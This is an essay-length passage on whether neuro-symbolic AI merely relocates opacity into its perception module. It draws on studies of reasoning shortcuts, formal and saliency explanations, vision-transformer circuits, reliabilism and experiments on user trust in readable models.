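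To change this, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added a symbol for "black and white" and a rule that a horse-like, striped animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of retraining raised the rule's degree of truth from 0.09 to 0.94. The network's score for "zebra" on the quagga picture fell to 0.08, while its score for "horse-like and striped" was 0.97, so the correction changed the conclusion but kept the two symbols it was based on.

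This demonstration is promising, but it covers a single example. A network that never called anything a zebra would also satisfy the new rule, and the paper gives no score for ordinary zebras after retraining. The correction also depends on the new symbols being grounded correctly. If the "black and white" classifier had learned to respond to grassland, the user would have unknowingly added a rule about grassland.

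Users of the braking car could correct it in the same way, but they would have to notice the problem first. An engineer who reads only the trace "red light, therefore stop" has no reason to object. She needs to see the image as well, or to ask a question such as "Is 'red light' ever true when 'green light' is?"

### Does a correct symbol mean that people understand it?

Suppose the checks and remedies succeed, and "pedestrian" is active exactly when a pedestrian is present. If the trace lists "pedestrian" as the reason the car stopped, the engineer then knows that a pedestrian on the road made it stop. She can also predict what the car will do if the rule changes, and for many purposes she needs no further understanding.

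She still doesn't know how the module recognised the pedestrian. It may have used the outline of a body, the movement of legs or a pattern that has no name. Any of these could produce the correct symbol, so correct grounding doesn't make the perception module less opaque. Similarly, if a sniffer dog always sits beside explosives and never beside anything else, its handler can rely on the signal without knowing which molecules the dog smells.

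People can also understand a system whose symbols are wrongly grounded. An engineer who knows that her car reports every pedestrian as a red light can still interpret its reports correctly despite the wrong name.

The module's opacity matters most when the engineer cannot be sure that it will keep assigning the symbol correctly. The formal checks assume that the module treats all images of the same situation alike, and a test set contains only the kinds of images that somebody collected. Neither can establish how the module will respond to a pedestrian in a costume, or to a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. If the engineer knew which features the module relied on, she could make a reasonable guess about such cases before the car encountered them.

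## Can the perception module itself be explained?

A rule trace ends at the symbols, so explaining the symbols requires a separate method. Some methods find the part of the image that a symbol depends on, which could show the engineer that "red light" came from a shop sign. Others try to describe what the network computed from those pixels. She would need that description to predict how the network would respond to a different sign.

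### Which pixels are enough?

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, proposed explaining a hybrid system backwards, from the answer to the symbols and from each symbol to its pixels. Both stages look for an abductive explanation. This is a set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. For a function κ, an actual input v and a set X of its parts, the guarantee is

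$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \text{ in } X, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

The method requires each symbol to have a separate input, so this example uses the version of the car with one camera on the traffic light and another on the road. The light is red, the road is empty, and the car stops. The first stage drops "pedestrian", because a red light leads to "stop" whether or not anyone is crossing. It keeps "red light", because without it nothing would guarantee a stop. To explain "go", it has to keep both symbols. If there is a red light and a pedestrian, either is enough to guarantee a stop, so the method returns one and omits the other.

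The second stage does the same with the pixels of the traffic light image. A program picks a pixel and uses a verifier, which can prove statements about a network, to check whether changing that pixel could change the output. If not, the program frees the pixel, and otherwise it keeps it fixed.

A simple example is a detector with only four pixels. It adds up their redness, each between 0 and 1, and reports a red light if the total is at least 1.4. The image has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The program can free the fourth pixel, since the others add up to 2.4. It can also free the third, which leaves 1.7. Freeing the second as well would leave 0.9, so that pixel stays, and so does the first. The explanation consists of the first two pixels. If the program had started with the first pixel and worked forwards, it would have ended with the second and third.

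The explanation therefore depends partly on the order in which pixels are freed. Paul and colleagues free dark pixels and those near the edge early, so the pixels that remain tend to be bright and central. They report that this makes the explanations look better, but it also means that a neat digit in the remaining pixels partly reflects their choice of order.

A weaker version of the guarantee covers only images close to the original. If no pixel in the example may change by more than 0.3, the total can't fall below 1.5, so the program frees all four pixels and the explanation is empty. The empty explanation is correct, but the engineer learns only that no small change would alter the output.

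The researchers' largest task was a puzzle based on Pacman. A grid of 25 small pictures contains an actor, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system has to find the length of the shortest ghost-free path from the actor to the flag. For comparison, they used SHAP, a common method that scores each pixel by its contribution to the output but gives no guarantee.

| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Share of the image | Time |
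|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, guarantee for all images | 1,617 | 16.2% | 8 min 13 s |
| Two stages, guarantee for nearby images | 1,033 | 10.3% | 10 min 4 s |
| First stage as above, then SHAP | 1,728 | 17.3% | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 456 | 4.6% | 20 h 45 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural network | 7,038 | 70.4% | 5 min 14 s |

*(Averages for the Pacman puzzle.)*

The smallest explanation is the least useful. Its 456 pixels are scattered over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues write that it "makes no sense". The two-stage explanations include only the cells that matter for the path, an average of 4.4 out of 25.

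Those cells make up 17.8 per cent of the image, and the explanation with the full guarantee fixes 16.2 per cent, or about 91 per cent of the pixels in the cells it selects. In a task with ten handwritten digits, the corresponding figure is 59 per cent. Nearly all the reduction in the Pacman puzzle thus came from the rules, which people could already read. Fixing nine-tenths of a picture hardly narrows down what the network responded to.

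The networks were also tiny. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten units each. The verifier could not explain the larger, purely neural networks in a reasonable time, and a module for dashcam images would probably be too large for it as well. Such a module would also break the condition about separate inputs if it read both symbols from the same picture.

Suppose the method nevertheless worked on such a module and returned 500 pixels on the body of a woman crossing the road. This would prove that the module outputs "pedestrian" as long as those pixels keep their values. It would not show whether those pixels matter because of her outline, her coat or the position of her legs, so the engineer could not predict the output for a man in a different coat. The method would also return a sufficient set of pixels for the life-size photograph on the side of a bus if the module classified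 it as a pedestrian.

### Which pixels had the most influence?

Saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, are much quicker to produce but can fail to reflect what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that reflects learned weights should change when those weights are replaced. Maps from some methods did change, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed much the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked like plausible explanations because they traced the edges in the picture.

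This test is better than judging a map by whether it looks sensible. In one task Paul and colleagues used, the system decides whether a string of handwritten bits fits a pattern. When applied to a purely neural network, SHAP produced a map that emphasised the first digit of one string, although that digit was irrelevant to the pattern. The researchers count this against the explanation, but the network may have relied on that digit, in which case the map correctly showed a fault in the network.

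Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the learned weights. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) says that such methods show "where" a model focuses and not "what" it has learned. A map that highlights the woman can rule out that the module responded only to the stripes of the crossing, but it would look much the same whether the module had used her outline or her coat.

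### Does this part look like that one?

Some networks give a more informative explanation by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. (The method that uses labelled prototypes against reasoning shortcuts compares whole images.) *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known design and used it to identify birds. During training, the network matches each prototype to a patch of a training image, which people can look at. To classify a new image, it compares every part with the prototypes and computes its answer from a weighted sum of the similarities. Such a perception module could support "pedestrian" by showing the head and legs in the new image beside the matching training patches.

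This gives the engineer an example of the evidence as well as its location. However, two pictures can be alike in shape, colour or texture, and the network does not show which of these mattered. It also measures similarity between lists of numbers computed from the patches, and this measure need not agree with what people see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues changed a picture in ways people could hardly notice, and the network then matched its prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach.

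In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of image patches that such networks had matched, and their ratings often disagreed with the networks'. Participants also tended to believe explanations of wrong predictions. A pair of matching pictures therefore explains the label "pedestrian" only if the engineer sees the same similarity that the network used to match them, and she can't establish that from the pair alone.

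### What did the network compute?

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out what it computed. Marra and colleagues recommend two ways of doing this alongside a rule trace. One is to find a circuit, the part of the network mainly responsible for a particular output. The other is to train a replacement model, which replaces some of the original calculations with features that people can interpret.

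Recent studies apply these methods to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention passes information between patches, and a block called an MLP then transforms each patch's information separately. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express a layer's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

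The 2025 study of residual replacement models labelled about 6,600 such features by hand and traced how they feed into one another. This shows what the network responds to in an image, as well as where. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the features in the early layers responded to green. Detectors for round shapes appeared by layer 6, detectors for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

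The same method showed that the "freight car" feature drew on features for containers and wheels, but also on one for graffiti, because freight cars in the training photographs often had graffiti on them. In a test on seven classes, the researchers switched off misleading features like the graffiti one. The model's score for telling images of the real thing from images that contained only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. An engineer who suspected that "red light" depended on queues of cars would want this kind of evidence.

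How much of the computation such a circuit captures is less clear. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's score m for a class the circuit C retains by itself, compared with the full model G and with an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The study reports 94 per cent for an ordinary vision transformer and 82 per cent for CLIP, compared with 30 and 27 per cent for random circuits. These figures are averages over circuits of many sizes, so they don't apply to the Granny Smith diagram, which keeps only three features per layer. When the researchers switched off features in one layer, the activity of later features in the circuit fell by an average of 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in random circuits. The connections are therefore partly real, but much of the influence on each feature comes from elsewhere. The method also bypasses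 attention, so it doesn't explain how the model combined evidence from different patches.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for important connections rather than features. In one transformer, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recognise a class almost perfectly. They also found the circuit through which written words in a picture mislead CLIP. Weakening it cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the circuit carries the misleading information, but a list of connections does not describe that information. Żukowska and colleagues leave identifying the most meaningful neurons within those connections to future work.

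Their procedure could also miss the dependence that worries the engineer. To find a class's circuit, they compare each image with a copy that keeps the background but not the object. Connections that carry only background information behave the same for both images, so the method tends to leave them out. A circuit for "red light" found this way might contain nothing about the queue of cars, even if the symbol depended on it.

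Replacement models lose accuracy when they substitute for too much of a network. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced the MLP blocks of CLIP with readable approximations. Accuracy on a set of 100 object classes stayed at 80.4 per cent with the last five of twelve layers replaced, but fell to 68.9 per cent with all twelve replaced. On another set, it fell from 61.7 to 51.1 per cent. Individually, the approximations matched the earliest layers almost perfectly and were worst for the middle layers. But each replaced layer passes its errors on to the next, so errors that start early have more layers in which to accumulate. The approximation therefore represents the late layers well but the whole path from image to output less well, and it does not cover attention.

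Even an accurate circuit needs names for its features. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" from a face and fire. They added random noise to the paths that carried half the measured influence. At one noise level, this cut the probability of the right label about sevenfold, while the same noise in random paths had almost no effect. However, the features' names came from another neural model, which listed what was visible in each icon. A feature that responds to both red and circles is named "red" if the icon contains no circle.

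Ding and colleagues had people check 300 links between named features and abstract ideas. Among the links where most annotators agreed, they saw a specific relation in 74.6 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for mismatched pairs. The names are therefore much better than chance, but people saw no specific relation in about a quarter of these links. The researchers call their circuits useful approximations, not exhaustive accounts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from a larger graph.

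These methods come closer to explaining a symbol than pixel maps do, because they can identify a property such as "green" and test whether removing it changes the output. The four studies of vision transformers examined image classifiers and general vision models, not the perception module of a hybrid system. The results for CLIP are still relevant because some developers take their symbols from that model.

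### Where can the definitions end?

Explaining the perception module in terms of features raises the same question about the features. Suppose the engineer defines "pedestrian" as a head above a pair of legs and adds this to the rule layer. The trace now reads "head and legs, therefore pedestrian, therefore stop". She can check more of the trace, and legs without a head would alert her to a possible error. But "head" and "legs" each need a detector, just as Harnad's "zebra" needed detectors for horses and stripes. Defining a leg by its shape would in turn require a detector for shapes. The definition of "pedestrian" also excludes anyone whose legs are hidden behind a van.

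The regress can end at measurable quantities. A program could define a red lamp as a round area whose colour and brightness lie within stated ranges, and anyone could recompute the area's shape, colour and brightness from the pixels. Learned features sometimes reduce to similar quantities. In the transformer with the Granny Smith circuit, features for colour contrast feed a detector for lines, which feeds a detector for curves. A contrast is a difference between pixel values, so it needs no further detector.

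The steps between detecting a contrast and recognizing a leg are hard to explain. Annotators in the 2025 study found features in the middle layers the hardest to interpret. Some of these features responded to the space between two objects, others to vanishing points. The number of features is another obstacle. Ding and colleagues used 49,152 per layer, with up to 1,024 active at a time, which is too many for anyone to follow even if every step were simple arithmetic.

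The engineer could instead stop breaking symbols down once she reaches detectors that have tested well. But then she could have accepted "pedestrian" on the same grounds without defining it by parts. Splitting the symbol helps only if the parts are easier to test than the whole or if their failures are easier to notice. "Round and red" probably meets that condition, because she can vary colour and shape systematically. "Leg" may not, since legs vary in clothing and position as much as pedestrians do.

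A third possibility is to stop at a network whose circuit people understand. An engineer with a specific question doesn't need a name for every feature. To find out whether "red light" depends on a queue of cars, she could look for features that respond to queues, switch them off, and compare the symbol's values on pictures with and without queues. The freight car experiment suggests this can work.

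A successful test confirms only the dependence she looked for. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for the same class, traced from different samples of images, shared only 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. They suggest that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. If so, switching off one route from the queue to "red light" may leave another in place, so she would have to test the symbol again on new pictures.

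## Is opacity in one place better than opacity throughout?

The word "relocated" suggests that a hybrid system contains as much opacity as an ordinary network, only in a different place. The argument about rule traces establishes only that some opacity remains, not whether people understand more of the braking car than of a single network that goes straight from image to "stop". Zhang and Sheng, who gave most hybrid systems poor ratings, call the results for explainability "less evident than imagined". They find the improvement smaller than expected but do not deny that there is one.

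A hybrid design leaves an engineer with fewer unanswered questions, although its perception module for dashcam images may have as many opaque weights as a network that outputs the action directly. With the direct network, she doesn't know which things on the road affect the car's action, how they combine, or what she would have to change if the traffic law changed. In the hybrid, she can look all of this up in the rules, but she still doesn't know what makes each symbol true.

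She gains this only if the rules contribute to the decision. In 15 of the 27 maps that fit the car's training data, one symbol by itself is true exactly when the car should stop. In a car with one of these maps, the rule layer only copies the network's decision, so "relocated" is the right word. A car with correct symbols has the same rule layer, so the engineer can't tell from the rules which car she has.

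Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe the gain more precisely. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is understanding how the code brings about the result. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular data and hardware. A system can have one without the others, and Creel recommends seeking partial transparency where full transparency is impossible.

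The rule layer does well on all three counts. The rule is the algorithm, a programmer can follow the code that applies it, and the trace records how it was applied to one image. The engineer knows the algorithm that trained the perception module but not the procedure the module learned. She can read the module's code, which is mostly multiplications and additions, without understanding how they produce the label "pedestrian". She could even store every intermediate value for one image, but she couldn't interpret the record.

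### What people gain, and on what conditions

Marra and colleagues argue that a person who finds a wrong symbol in a trace can correct it to improve the prediction, and may be able to retrain the model to avoid the same mistake in similar cases. This is one of several practical benefits of confining opacity to perception, but each depends on a condition that shortcuts or leakage can remove.

| Benefit | What it requires | What can remove it |
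|---|---|---|
| Fewer unanswered questions | Rules that do part of the work | A shortcut in which one symbol already contains the answer |
| A separate test for each symbol | Labelled images from the conditions of use | Leakage, since a test of "yes" or "no" misses what else the score carries |
| Errors traceable to perception or to rules | Someone who compares the trace with the scene | A shortcut, as long as the answers are right and nobody looks |
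| Rules that outsiders can challenge | Rules short enough to read | A shortcut, if the amended rule needs a distinction the module has lost |
| Corrections to single symbols | A next stage that uses only the symbols' stated values | Leakage, since a correction can erase what the next stage relied on |

Testing the rules and the symbols separately saves the most work. A developer can't photograph every combination of thirty symbols, but can check the rules by logic and each symbol on its own set of labelled images, and these sets can share many photographs. This works only if the neural module detects each thing equally well whatever else is in the scene. A module that misses pedestrians mainly when a red light is behind them would pass a test that only showed pedestrians at green lights. According to Marra and colleagues, determining when guarantees about individual components extend to the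 complete system is an open research problem.

Tracing an error is easier than preventing it. If the car drives on while someone is crossing, the engineer can compare the picture with the trace. "Pedestrian: false" means that perception failed, and "pedestrian: true" means that the rules did. With the direct network, she would know only that the answer was wrong. The trace still helps somewhat when the module has learned a reasoning shortcut. When the ambulance drove at a person in the road, anyone with the picture and the trace could have seen that the module had output a red light and no pedestrian. But a single case wouldn't show that the module did this with every pedestrian, and in the original car the mistake caused no wrong answers that would have prompted anyone to look.

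Outsiders can challenge the rules, and this benefit depends least on correct symbols. Before the car has driven anywhere, a lawyer can read the braking rule and object that it omits stop signs. Her objection is sound whatever the module has learned. With a direct network, she would have to discover the omission from the car's behaviour. If the rule is amended, however, the symbols must be correct for the change to have the effect she intends.

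### Witnesses, microscopes and espresso machines

Courts accept a witness's report that the light was red even though she can't explain how her visual system detects red. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) defends a similar attitude to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. A process is essentially opaque, in the paper's sense, if human limitations make it impossible for a person to access and survey all the relevant steps. A sceptic concludes that nobody has good grounds to believe a simulation's results.

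Their answer is computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields true results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a good cup of espresso comes from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, the next cup will probably be good too, and a person can expect that without understanding how the machine works.

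People do need evidence that the machine is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of it. The first, verification and validation, checks that the software computes what its designers intended and that its results match measurements of the real thing. The second, robustness analysis, looks for results shared by models that were built differently. The other two are expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. They also expect people to have reasons for trusting the checking methods, which traditional reliabilism does not require.

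Validating the symbol "pedestrian" means testing it on labelled images. Robustness analysis and a good driving record are less helpful, because networks with different designs can rely on the same shortcut and still give right answers.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and compares algorithms with microscopes. Biologists trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics, partly because it shows things they already know about, and partly because a trained community can accept or reject what somebody claims to have seen. No theory comparable to optics predicts that a certain set of weights will detect pedestrians, so trust in a perception module depends more on testing. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability supplies only defeasible reasons, which later evidence can overturn.

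Creel agrees that a record of success matters but doesn't think it is enough. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists must discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect every second. One group considered letting a deep network choose which to keep, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to check and understand how the selection worked. Creel argues that people need some view of a computation's process to detect faults, because they often have no other way to verify its result. She also points out that on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, knowing only the inputs and outputs of a black box is not enough for an explanation.

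Reliabilism by itself does not favour hybrids. If a direct network nearly always stops when it should, a passenger has good grounds to believe that stopping was right, but she gets no explanation of why it stopped. In a hybrid, the perception module also outputs symbols such as "red light" and "pedestrian". If the module is reliable about each of them, the passenger has good grounds to believe the premises of the trace, and she can check that the conclusion follows. She then has a justified explanation of the stop even though she knows nothing about the weights. This seems to be the best argument for confining opacity to perception, and it depends entirely on the reliability of the symbols.

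### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that machines are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and they worry that some proposed regulations demand more transparency from machines than is necessary or helpful. People justify their actions to one another by citing their beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations of that kind, roughly like "It stopped because there was a red light", to descriptions of a system's internal architecture.

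Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

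Both premises are doubtful in the case of the braking car. A driver may be wrong about why she stopped, but other people can usually assume that by "red light" she means a red light, because they have corrected her use of such words since childhood. A module trained on "stop" and "go" has had no such correction. The second premise leaves out the number of cars. A driver with poor eyesight endangers the people around one car, whereas a manufacturer may install the same faulty module in a million cars. That is a reason to ask for more evidence about the module, even if it and the driver are equally opaque.

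The charge of a double standard succeeds against the version of the relocation argument that says a trace can't explain anything until somebody has explained the perception module. By that standard, no witness could ever explain anything either. But even under a more lenient standard, a witness who mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light gives false testimony, and courts can check how good her eyesight is. It is similarly fair to ask developers to show how reliable a perception module is for each symbol, under the conditions in which people will use it.

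### Reliable about what, and where?

Durán and Formanek's account of validation already includes this demand. Validators compare a model with measurements, extend the comparison to the conditions of intended use, and ask whether their estimated accuracy there is sufficient. Durán warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, although reports suggested that IBM exaggerated some of its claims. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

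*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that which of two agents is more reliable can depend on the level of detail at which people measure reliability. For instance, a perception module might miss 1 per cent of pedestrians overall and 6 per cent at night, while human drivers miss 2 per cent overall and 3 per cent at night. The module is then more reliable overall but less reliable at night, and a passenger travelling at night should care about the night-time comparison.

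The number of images such a test needs is easy to estimate. If a module missed 1 per cent of pedestrians, the chance that it would detect every one in 300 independent test images is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A perfect score on 300 images is therefore fairly good evidence that the module misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians like those in the images. The developer needs another 300 images of pedestrians at night and 300 of people in wheelchairs, and she needs images without pedestrians to count false alarms. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, she needs a perfect score on about 30,000 images for each condition. If she retrains the module, she has to test it again.

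This is a lot of work, but it is finite, and she can publish the results for each symbol separately. A regulator could then permit the car to rely on "red light" everywhere and on "pedestrian" only by day.

### Do readable models earn too much trust?

Critics also worry that a hybrid's users, who see a rule in plain words, may stop looking for mistakes. A direct network gives its users no reasons, so they know that they don't understand it. Opacity in one place could therefore do more harm than opacity throughout.

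*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on how a readable model affects its users. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model that multiplied each feature by a number and added up the results. Some saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every group, so only the presentation differed.

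In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the numbers of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

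A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of the readable model disappeared. The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the readable model again corrected its mistakes less when they saw no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among people who saw it.

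These results partly support the critics, since readable models made people worse at noticing certain errors. They are weaker evidence that readability creates unearned trust. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but in the second there was no significant difference. The best explanation for the fourth experiment is that people overlooked the strange apartment, not that they trusted the model too much. The researchers could also work out in advance which apartments the model would misprice because its numbers were readable.

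The participants could also see the true number of bedrooms on the screen, an advantage that readers of rule traces may lack. An engineer who sees only "red light: true" has nothing to compare it with. The third experiment suggests that it would help to show her the picture and ask what she sees before she reads the trace. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. Warnings have better support, because the researchers assigned them at random.

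Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied trust more directly. They built a classifier to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and its inputs included race and gender. They produced three explanations of the classifier, each a set of readable rules that agreed with it on 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Forty-one law students each saw either the classifier or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

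| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | no | no | 70% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss. The students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. When six others could question the system about different groups of defendants, only one trusted it.

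The explanations could mislead because other features carried much the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that when acceptable features are correlated with a prohibited one, an explanation can mention only the acceptable features and still always agree with a classifier that uses the prohibited one.

The students' rules imitated the classifier from outside, whereas a rule trace shows the braking rule the car actually uses. Nobody can therefore hide a prohibited feature by leaving it out of the trace, but somebody can still hide it inside a symbol. If a rule refers to "nervous" and the perception module has learned to respond partly to skin colour, a reader will find no mention of race in the rule. The law students' answers suggest that many readers would be satisfied with such a rule.

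Neither experiment tested a hybrid system. Researchers need to test systems that have a perception module to measure how much people trust a trace containing a false symbol and how often they notice the error.

### Red lights and suspicious behaviour

Most examples so far have been symbols such as "red light", whose correct value people can agree on by looking at a picture. A car that uses a few such symbols is the best case for confined opacity. Its developers can write down what counts as a red light, label test images, measure the errors at night and in rain, and publish the results. Passengers then have about as much reason to accept "red light, therefore stop" as to accept a reading from a well-tested instrument.

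A security system in a car park might instead use the rule "if there is suspicious behaviour, alert a guard". The rule is as readable as the car's, but all the difficult judgement lies in classifying behaviour as suspicious. The module's classification determines whom the guard will question, and the trace only repeats that classification. Here the critics are right that the readable layer has only moved the opacity elsewhere.

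Testing can't establish the accuracy of this symbol in the way it can for "red light". Suppose two people label the same recordings and agree on 70 per cent of them. A module that always matched the first person would be 100 per cent accurate by her labels and 70 per cent accurate by the other's, and nothing in the recordings would settle which figure to use. Even if everyone agreed, the labels would record what these people find suspicious, but a person reading the trace would probably take the symbol as a fact about the man in the car park.

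Durán discusses a real system with this problem, a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" from facial features alone. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original result reflected some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's output, however accurate, doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to either. A hybrid that passed the network's output to a rule as the symbol "criminal" would have the same fault, even though its trace would be very readable.

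Many useful symbols lie between these extremes. Durán's example is "healthy", which a programmer can define by normal ranges of biological measurements. But some communities consider blood transfusions harmful and would call anyone who has had one unhealthy. Once the programmer codes one definition, the system applies it to everybody. A symbol called "measurements within the normal range" would be easier to test and harder to misread.

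The car park's developers could likewise replace "suspicious behaviour" with "tried the doors of three cars within ten minutes". They would have to detect hands and car doors, which is hard, but people could label those in a recording and mostly agree. The thresholds of three cars and ten minutes would be written in the rule, where a lawyer or a customer could object to them. A man the guard stopped could answer the accusation by showing he had forgotten where he parked.
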